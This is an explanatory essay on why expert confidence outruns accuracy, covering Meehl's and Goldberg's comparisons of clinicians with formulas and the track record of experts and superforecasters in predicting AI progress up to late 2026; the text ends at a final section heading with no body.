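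The hot stove effect is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show how ordinary learning can produce this result. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. They keep choosing an option they overrate, which lets them discover the mistake, but they stop choosing one they underrate and so never learn that it was better than they thought.

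For example, suppose 100 managers each try a new process that works 60% of the time. It fails on the first attempt for 40 of them, and they abandon it. The other 60 keep using it and eventually learn how reliable it is. If the 40 go on believing that it never works, the average estimate across all 100 is 36%. The 40 needn't have been foolish to give up something that had just failed, but they will never get the evidence that would change their minds.

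Denrell and March conclude that learning is biased against both risky and new options. A risky option is more likely to produce a bad early result, even if it is good on average. People or organisations can therefore seem to dislike risk or change when they have simply learned from experience. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias because people give an unlucky option more chances, but they also stay longer with bad options.

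The effect doesn't require people to give up an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who only choose an option less often after a bad impression. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a version that concerns the opinions of groups. One can imagine it happening to a restaurant whose first few reviews are bad, since fewer people will then go there and write better ones.

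Under the hot stove effect, people keep trying the options they overrate, but this corrects their overconfidence only if they see what those options would have produced without their help. The personnel manager overrates the test and keeps using it, but the mentors make the results look good every time.

### Why confidence survives the evidence

Missing and distorted feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes stay confident after receiving accurate feedback. The best-known example is Kahneman's own experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, which he describes in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011).

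Kahneman helped assess candidates for officer training. In one test, eight candidates who didn't know one another had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. Neither they nor the log could touch the wall, and the log couldn't touch the ground. If anything went wrong, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper when another man's mistake ruined the attempt. They felt that the stress revealed each man's true nature, and they made definite predictions, for example that one candidate would never make it and another would be a star.

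Every few months, the assessors compared their forecasts with the opinions of commanders at the officer-training school. The forecasts were better than blind guesses, "but not by much". The assessors were downcast for a while, but they were almost as confident as before when the next candidates arrived. Kahneman compared this experience to visual illusions, which still look convincing to people who know they are false, and called it the "illusion of validity".

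The feedback was also incomplete, because the assessors had rejected quite a few candidates as too weak and the school couldn't grade people who never attended. As with the hiring test, this would make the assessments look less accurate than they were across all candidates. The assessors may have been better at spotting hopeless candidates than the figures showed. But this wouldn't justify their confidence about the men who did attend, whose results they could see.

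*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports less dismal figures for the army's Officer Selection Board. The board's experienced officers knew of research that put the correlation between their predictions and later performance at about 0.2 to 0.4. In more than 200 cases, they also predicted the final grade each successful candidate would get at officer school. They predicted too few failures, but otherwise their predicted grades were spread almost exactly like the real ones.

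That spread was far too wide for such modest accuracy. If two measures have a correlation of r, the best linear prediction for a candidate who is z standard deviations above average on one is r × z standard deviations above average on the other. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate 2 standard deviations above average on the assessment should be predicted to finish only 0.6 standard deviations above average. The officers should therefore have predicted very few outstanding grades. Instead they predicted the top two grades as often as the school awarded them, though they couldn't reliably tell who would get them. This evidence is harder to dismiss than Kahneman's story, which is one man's memory, because many experienced judges who knew the research still made predictions that were too extreme.

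People are more confident in predictions based on consistent information. For example, they predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C. To test whether this could mislead people, Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted college performance equally well, but that the two tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other pair were not. Participants were more confident when they used the correlated pair, even though it allowed less accurate predictions.

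The correlated pair is worse because its second test mostly repeats the first. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the tests have a correlation of c with each other, the best combination of the two has this correlation with grades:

R = r × √(2 / (1 + c))

Suppose each test's scores have a correlation (r) of 0.4 with the outcome they are used to predict. Combining two tests raises this to about 0.57 if the tests are uncorrelated with each other. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, the combined figure is only about 0.42, hardly better than one test alone. Yet the correlated tests usually give similar scores, so the student seems easier to judge.

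The army assessors probably had a similar problem. Two people who watch the same men struggle with the same log, and then discuss what they saw, will often agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it feels, because the same chance events, such as who was standing near the wall, affect what both of them see.

More information can also increase confidence faster than accuracy. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found in 1965 that the more people read of a patient's case study, the more they overestimated their own accuracy. The extra details probably made it easier to tell a convincing story about the patient.

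Organisations can sustain the illusion by rewarding people for luck. Kahneman analysed eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers at a firm that based their bonuses mainly on those results. As with the poker players, lasting differences in skill would have kept the rankings fairly stable, but the average correlation between rankings across all 28 pairs of years was 0.01. The executives didn't seem to doubt this result, but neither they nor the advisers seemed troubled by it. One executive told him afterwards, "I have done very well for the firm".

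Kahneman and Klein note, however, that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist making judgments outside their area of competence. They suggest that people learn the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. The form of the feedback may also matter, since weather forecasters learn how each forecast turned out. Kahneman and his colleague learned that their predictions were poor in general, which they could accept without doubting their judgment of the next candidate.

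## Why do simple formulas match or beat experienced clinicians?

In 1955, while still an army psychologist, Kahneman read Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). According to Kahneman and Klein, the book helped him make sense of his poor predictions about officer candidates. Meehl, a Minnesota psychologist, had collected studies in which a professional and a formula predicted the same thing about the same people.

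In clinical prediction, a person combines the information in their head, perhaps after talking it over with colleagues. In statistical prediction, someone puts the information into a fixed formula or table, which always gives the same answer for the same information. The methods differ in how they combine information, but either can use any kind of information. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula as a number, and a psychologist can interpret a page of test scores by intuition.

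### Meehl's 1954 review

In the earliest of these studies, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

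Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they expected a man to succeed on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, but when they expected him to fail, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time. Meehl gives the formula's accuracy as 76% for predictions of success and 69% for predictions of failure, which is slightly worse than the psychiatrists on success and much better on failure. Recht gives 86% and 51%, for a cut-off of ten favourable facts, which is at least as good as both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. The psychiatrists also had an advantage, because they could call a case doubtful and make no prediction.

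In another study, Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Experienced counsellors had the same two numbers, several more test results and an eight-page form about the student's life, and they interviewed each student. The clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions.

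Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict the selection was, and concluded that the formula was about equal or superior in all but one (reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Grove and Meehl (1996) add in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

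Meehl noted several limits of the evidence. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis. Little was known about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had tested a formula on the same people they used to build it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. On the other hand, about half of the formulas with several variables used weights chosen by judgment or another crude method, so better formulas were probably possible.

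### Does the pattern hold?

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians in judgments about health or human behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no substantial difference in the other 65. A method counted as better if its lead was at least roughly as large as 60% correct against 50%.

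If anything, the comparison was unfair to the formulas. Grove and Meehl, who describe the same project, note that no study gave the formula more information than the clinician, and most gave the clinician more. They looked for a type of prediction or clinician that would explain the eight exceptions, but found nothing the eight had in common.

Formulas and experts tied in nearly half of the studies, so "formulas beat experts" overstates the result. A tie can still be a reason to use the formula, because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a decision made by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as one made by a supervised clerk using a formula. But the formula isn't always cheaper. Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test, which a clinician earning $30 an hour could usually do in 10 to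 40 minutes.

Later reviews mostly agree. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht summarises, 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians. But *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found, from a limited number of studies, that formal rules were rarely better than doctors' own judgment at diagnosing disease. Generally, the method that missed fewer sick patients also raised more false alarms.

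One possible reason is that doctors have had more chance to learn, because they can often test for a disease they suspect and soon find out whether they were right, whereas a parole board has to wait years. The review doesn't establish this, but it shows that the advantage of formulas is less general than Meehl's followers sometimes imply. The evidence for that advantage is strongest in predictions about what people will do.

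### A formula copied from the clinician

Some of the formulas in these studies had an advantage because researchers built them from past outcomes that the clinicians may never have seen. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg tested formulas without this advantage. He built a statistical model of each clinician using only that clinician's own judgments.

The clinicians were 29 psychologists whom Meehl had asked to judge 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. They saw each patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Many psychologists believed this required interpreting the whole pattern of scores in subtle ways, and that adding up the scores would be a poor substitute.

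For each psychologist, Goldberg found the set of 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then used the weights to rate the patients again, and compared both sets of ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses. The weights gave more accurate ratings than the psychologist did for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg found the weights using only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 79% of the time, so their advantage didn't depend on using the same patients for both steps.

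The copies often predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did, but only slightly. The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average copy's had 0.31. At one of the seven sites, the average psychologist did better than the copy (0.20 versus 0.13). The most accurate psychologist reached 0.39 across all the patients, while a simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44.

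A formula that copies a psychologist's judgments can be more accurate than the psychologist because people don't apply their own methods consistently. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same profile differently on Tuesday than on Monday, and these variations can only reduce accuracy. The formula uses the psychologist's general approach but applies it the same way every time.

Averaging works for a similar reason, since different people's random errors partly cancel out. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation was 0.35, better than the typical copy's. A copy of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

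### The lens model equation

The simplified equation for a judge's accuracy, G × Rₑ × Rₛ, assumes that only linear relations matter, meaning that each cue adds to or subtracts from the prediction by a fixed amount per point. The full version is:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

As before, Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, G is how well the person weights the cues, and Rₛ is the person's consistency. To calculate them, researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues, the first to predict the outcome and the second to predict the person's judgments. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and Rₛ is the correlation between the person's judgments and the second formula's predictions.

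The new term, C, is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the person uses predictive information that the linear formulas miss, such as an extra cue or a combination of scores.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, G is 0.9, Rₛ is 0.75 and C is 0. The second term of the equation is then zero, and the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.405. A perfectly consistent copy of the judge has an Rₛ of 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best linear formula also has perfect weights, so its accuracy is 0.6. The judge understands the task quite well, and about 70% of the gap between the judge and the best formula comes from inconsistency.

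A chess master might have values more like 0.95 for Rₑ, 0.98 for G and 0.95 for Rₛ. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody chooses good chess moves with a linear formula. The table compares both cases with the average psychologist in Goldberg's study.

| | Rₑ | G | Rₛ | C | Judge | Consistent copy | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary clinician | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
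| Chess-like judge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Goldberg's average psychologist | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The gap between the judge and the best formula shrinks from 0.195 to less than 0.07 in the chess-like case because the judge has learned nearly the right weights and applies them in nearly the same way each time. A more predictable environment alone would widen the gap. If the imaginary clinician kept the same G and Rₛ while Rₑ rose to 0.95, their accuracy would be 0.64 and the gap would grow to 0.31.

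Unlike the imaginary clinician, Goldberg's psychologists fell short mostly because they relied on the wrong scales or gave scales the wrong weight. Making them perfectly consistent would raise their accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.31, while correcting the weights as well would raise it to 0.46. The last figure is slightly inflated, because Goldberg fitted the best formula to the same patients he tested it on.

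The equation also shows why the copies won by so little. They gained about 0.07 from consistency but lost nearly 0.05 because they missed some real nonlinear patterns that the psychologists had noticed. So the psychologists were partly right to think that the profiles contained more than a weighted sum could capture, but they didn't gain enough from it to make up for their inconsistency.

### How common is inconsistency?

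Robin Hogarth, who described kind and wicked environments, and Natalia Karelaia combined about fifty years of lens model research. Their working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and their consistency, Rₛ, averaged 0.80. Consistent copies of the same people would have averaged about 0.64 in accuracy. The version published in 2008 under the same title covered 249 tasks from 86 papers. Kahneman and Klein describe it as strong support both for Goldberg's effect and for inconsistency as its cause.

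The imaginary clinician above would need a C of about 0.26 to match their own copy and about 0.37 to match the best formula, but the average C in the working paper was only 0.05. People sometimes see things that a simple formula leaves out, but usually not enough to match the formula's accuracy.

Most of these tasks came from laboratories, often with volunteers judging artificial cases, so the averages may not describe working professionals well. The copies' advantage was also smallest where the judges had more expertise or a chance to learn, and where they had to find the cues themselves. In a review by the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, copies did better than the people they were based on in eight tasks, equally well in two and worse in one. The eleven tasks included financial, marketing and personnel decisions as well as psychological ones.

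People were more consistent on more predictable tasks in the field studies, which looked at more realistic judgments (a correlation of 0.52), but the laboratory studies found no such relation. One explanation is that professionals in a predictable field have had years to settle on a stable method, while laboratory volunteers have only a few hours.

### Does clinical experience improve accuracy?

More training or experience improves clinicians' accuracy a little. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Paul Spengler and colleagues (2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more training or experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average clinician in this group would be more accurate than about 55% of those with less training or experience, compared with 50% if it made no difference. Grove and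 Meehl report that experience made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with formulas.

*Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (Goldberg et al., 2016) found that, on average, patients' outcomes became very slightly worse as therapists gained experience, although some therapists did improve. The study followed 170 therapists for an average of nearly five years, during which they treated more than 6,500 patients. Treatment outcomes depend on more than judgment, but therapists who were getting much better at understanding their patients would probably help them more.

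When Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, they found that experts were more consistent than novices. The experts didn't weight the cues better, though, and weren't more accurate overall. They seem to have settled on a method through experience without learning whether it was the right one.

Missing feedback probably explains much of this. Therapists, for example, seldom find out how their patients are doing a year after treatment. Parole interviewers never learn how the prisoners who are denied parole would have behaved if released, and they may wait years to hear about those who are granted it. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole interviewers in Pennsylvania whose ratings predicted essentially nothing about what prisoners did after release, with the largest correlation being 0.06.

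Even complete feedback on outcomes may not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed learning experiments and found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their judgment, although telling them how each cue was related to the outcome did help. This may be because a patient's relapse could have a dozen causes, so a therapist who learns of it still doesn't know which sign to take more seriously next time. Researchers can estimate each sign's weight for a formula by comparing hundreds of patients at once, which is very hard to do from memory.

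### When a formula can be used

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, because researchers score both sides by their average accuracy. Suppose we sort patients into groups whose recorded data are identical. Nothing in the data distinguishes the patients within a group, so a method that relies on the data has to give them all the same prediction. If a proportion q of the group relapses and the prediction is p, the group's average Brier score is:

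q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The score is best when the prediction, p, equals the group's relapse rate, q, so nobody using the same data can do better than predict that rate.

This is a good explanation of why formulas are hard to beat, but it doesn't fully explain the evidence. Real formulas only estimate the rates, often crudely, and many of the clinicians had extra information. So the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a clerk putting two numbers into a formula will do as well as a counsellor who has also interviewed the student.

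For a formula to work, someone must be able to define the outcome and record whether it happened, and the list of possible outcomes must be fairly short. The relevant facts must be in a form that a clerk or computer can use. There must also be enough similar past cases to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and the future must resemble the past. Meehl never thought formulas could replace clinicians on open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient.

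Formulas based on past data can lose accuracy because conditions often change. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Clinicians have the same problem, since their experience also comes from earlier patients. Grove and Meehl add that a formula can lose some accuracy in a new clinic and still outperform the clinicians there. For example, a formula that was 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere could lose 10% and remain ahead.

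Goldberg's method doesn't need outcome data, but it does need many of the judge's past judgments of similar cases, with the same cues recorded each time. In one test with only 33 patients, the copies beat the judges they were based on just 62% of the time. A copy also reproduces any error the judge makes consistently, so a copy of the typhoid doctor would still predict typhoid from the look of the tongue.

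### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will rightly ignore the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

People too often think they have found a broken leg, meaning a decisive fact that justifies overruling the formula. Suppose that a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right in 70% of ordinary cases. In 100 cases, a clinician correctly overrules it in two that do have a decisive fact, and also overrules it in ten ordinary cases that only feel unusual. Of the formula's predictions in those ten cases, seven were right and are now wrong, while three were wrong and are now right. The clinician gains two correct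 predictions from the first group and loses a net four from the second, ending up with two fewer than the formula alone.

Meehl proposed recording the cases in which a clinician says "this one is different" and checking how often the clinician is right. One study in his 1954 review had already tried something similar. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and when they knew the formula's predictions, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was only of borderline statistical significance. The result suggests that people should overrule a formula only for facts like a broken leg, which are easy to verify and almost settle the matter by themselves.

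A related objection is that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because if we knew all the causes in his case, we could predict for certain. Grove and Meehl reply by imagining a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette but can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and one with five. He will play only once, and the outcome may already be settled, but he would be foolish not to care which gun he picks. Allport's point is a good reason to look for more information, but it doesn't help a clinician who has no more to find.

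### Clinicians supply the cues

A formula relies on people to observe things like whether a patient seems withdrawn. In a 1941 study, Phyllis Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how well schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including some quite speculative ones from Freudian theory. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who didn't improve. The psychiatric staff, who made their predictions at a conference, identified 52% and 49%.

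Meehl's book describes an even sharper contrast, from social work. Skilled readers of case files rated several features of each client's first interview. A crude formula combining these ratings predicted the clients' later progress with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47 people. The same readers' direct predictions had no validity, so although they could recognise the relevant features, they couldn't combine them into a useful prediction.

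This helps reconcile Meehl's evidence with Klein's, since experts like the neonatal nurses can find the cues even if a formula is better at combining them. Karelaia and Hogarth also found signs that people contribute information of their own. In tasks with more than three cues, people's accuracy averaged 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.46 when researchers gave them the values. Goldberg concluded that where outcomes are available, experts should look for new cues and better ways to combine them, and leave the combining to a formula.

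### What "like clinical prediction" means

When someone describes a profession's judgment as being like clinical prediction, they don't have to mean that it is worthless. Goldberg's psychologists did better than chance, and so do most of the clinicians in this research. As a diagnosis, the phrase makes several claims, which call for different evidence:

| Claim | How to check it | Does this require known outcomes? |
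|---|---|---|
| People judge the same case differently on different occasions | Give them some cases twice, without telling them | No |
| People rely on the wrong cues, or weight them badly | Compare their weights with those that best predict the outcome | Yes |
| Experience adds little accuracy | Compare beginners and veterans on the same cases | Yes |
| A simple rule would do at least as well | Test both on new cases | Yes |

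A company could therefore find out fairly soon whether its AI model reviewers are consistent by giving them old test results again with the model's name removed. If their judgments changed, that would show that they could be more accurate. The company would learn much less from consistent judgments, because people can be consistently wrong, as the typhoid doctor was.

The other claims are harder to check, and the usual remedy for clinical prediction, a formula, may not be available. Burgess could build his formula because Illinois had records of 3,000 parolees that showed which of them had gone back to crime. If a profession had all the weaknesses of the clinicians and no such records, nobody could build a formula from outcomes or prove that one was better than the profession's own judgment.

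## How well have experts and skilled forecasters predicted AI progress?

Predictions about AI progress are easier to check than most clinical ones, because anyone can look up whether an AI model passed a test by a certain date.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts' predictions in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the project to Tetlock's surprise that respected analysts disagreed about something as basic as how the cold war was going. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. The experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations, much as Meehl's clinicians did no better than formulas. Tetlock published these results in 2005, and they led Kahneman and Klein to call long-range political forecasting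 impossible. But the experts had rarely received good feedback, so the study couldn't show how well people forecast with it.

### What forecasting tournaments changed

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament paid for by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a government falling by a certain date. Most questions closed within months. The organisers gave each forecaster a Brier score, where lower is better, and called the most accurate people superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146 and the regular forecasters' scored 0.195, a difference of about 25%.

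Only about 1.5% of the volunteers became superforecasters, and some of them must have been lucky. But Tetlock reported that about 70% of one year's superforecasters stayed in the top group the next year, which wouldn't happen by luck. Volunteers randomly chosen to receive about an hour's training in probabilistic reasoning were also roughly 10% more accurate over the year than those who got none.

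People can learn to forecast politics months ahead if someone writes questions with clear answers and keeps score. The tournaments don't show that anyone can learn to forecast decades ahead, since nobody gets the answers in time to learn from them. Kahneman and Klein may still be right about long-range forecasting.

AI is a difficult subject for forecasting tournaments, even over short periods. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of effort to write for concepts like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can). Asking several overlapping questions about the same concept helps, but it takes more effort and bores the forecasters. Most forecasts on record are therefore about things that are easy to define, such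 as test scores and revenue.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years, and others were about existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

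By 2025, 38 of the short-run questions had answers. Four of the AI results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* show how far participants underestimated progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
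| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on these four, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

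The climate questions suggest one reason, which is that experts in both fields expected more from technology than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The climate experts expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. The tournament's climate experts and AI experts were different people, so this doesn't prove that the AI experts were just optimistic. But we can't tell optimism from insight using four AI questions from a period of fast progress.

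Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

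### Does short-run accuracy help with long-run questions?

The institute also wanted to know whose views on existential risk deserved more trust. Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but researchers can check how accurate the same forecasters are on questions that resolve sooner. If the most accurate participants had tended to give low estimates of existential risk, for example, that would have been some reason to lower one's own estimate.

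The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

A good record on short-term forecasts is useful for judging someone's forecasts of human extinction only if the skill transfers. Forecasters can predict next year's hydrogen price from past prices, and they soon find out whether they were right. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Someone could therefore be excellent at extending trends and know no more than anyone else about extinction.

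The tournament may also have been too weak a test to show a real connection. It had only 38 resolved questions, many of them related. The participants were also fairly similar in accuracy, which makes a correlation look smaller, as it did with the job applicants who all had high test scores. But even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the accurate forecasters were right about 2100, because they might share an outlook that works for three-year forecasts but not for eighty-year ones.

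Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports a similar result in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, its analysis of a survey of 421 people. Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected this later. People can make similar forecasts for the next year while disagreeing about the next decade, so one year's results often can't show whose long-term view is right.

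### The record since 2024

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month it asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer and panel member, compared 18 months of predictions by several groups with what had happened. In his comparison, superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

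The table includes some of Todd's examples and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The "time horizon" is a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time.

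| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Panel's median expert, late 2025 | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest time horizon | Panel's median expert, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
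| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

The programming result is based on only 15 hard problems, of which the model solved five (33%), so solving a few more or fewer would have changed the percentage a lot. The forecast was still far too low, since the experts had expected models to need another five years.

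The mathematics forecast was off by 28 years. The survey's example of a major open problem was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

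Someone who gives an even chance by 2054 might still give a few per cent by 2026, so a median of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers thought 2026 was impossible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose question also counted AI that "substantially" assisted with a solution, reports that the panel gave a 10% chance by 2027 and that its median expert gave 60% by 2040. Much later forecasts were no better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at only 5%.

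Todd also did poorly in the comparison, having given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd's overall verdict is fairly informal, because Todd chose which predictions to compare and some were never meant as formal forecasts.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Other forecasts came much closer. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed answered around the end of 2024, and most of the three-quarters who had worked on or studied AI had done so for five years or less. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

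| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
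| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect, partly because some people answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on the test. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* compares answers from before and after the announcement. The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, and later answers were much higher. The survey therefore shows that people can revise their forecasts sensibly after a surprising result, but not that they predicted the result.

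Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

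Researchers also did well in an earlier survey. In 2016, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked 12 of those milestones and found that the median expert had been too early on six and too late on six, so AI experts haven't always underestimated progress. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% ranges, about as many as one would expect from 12.

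### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

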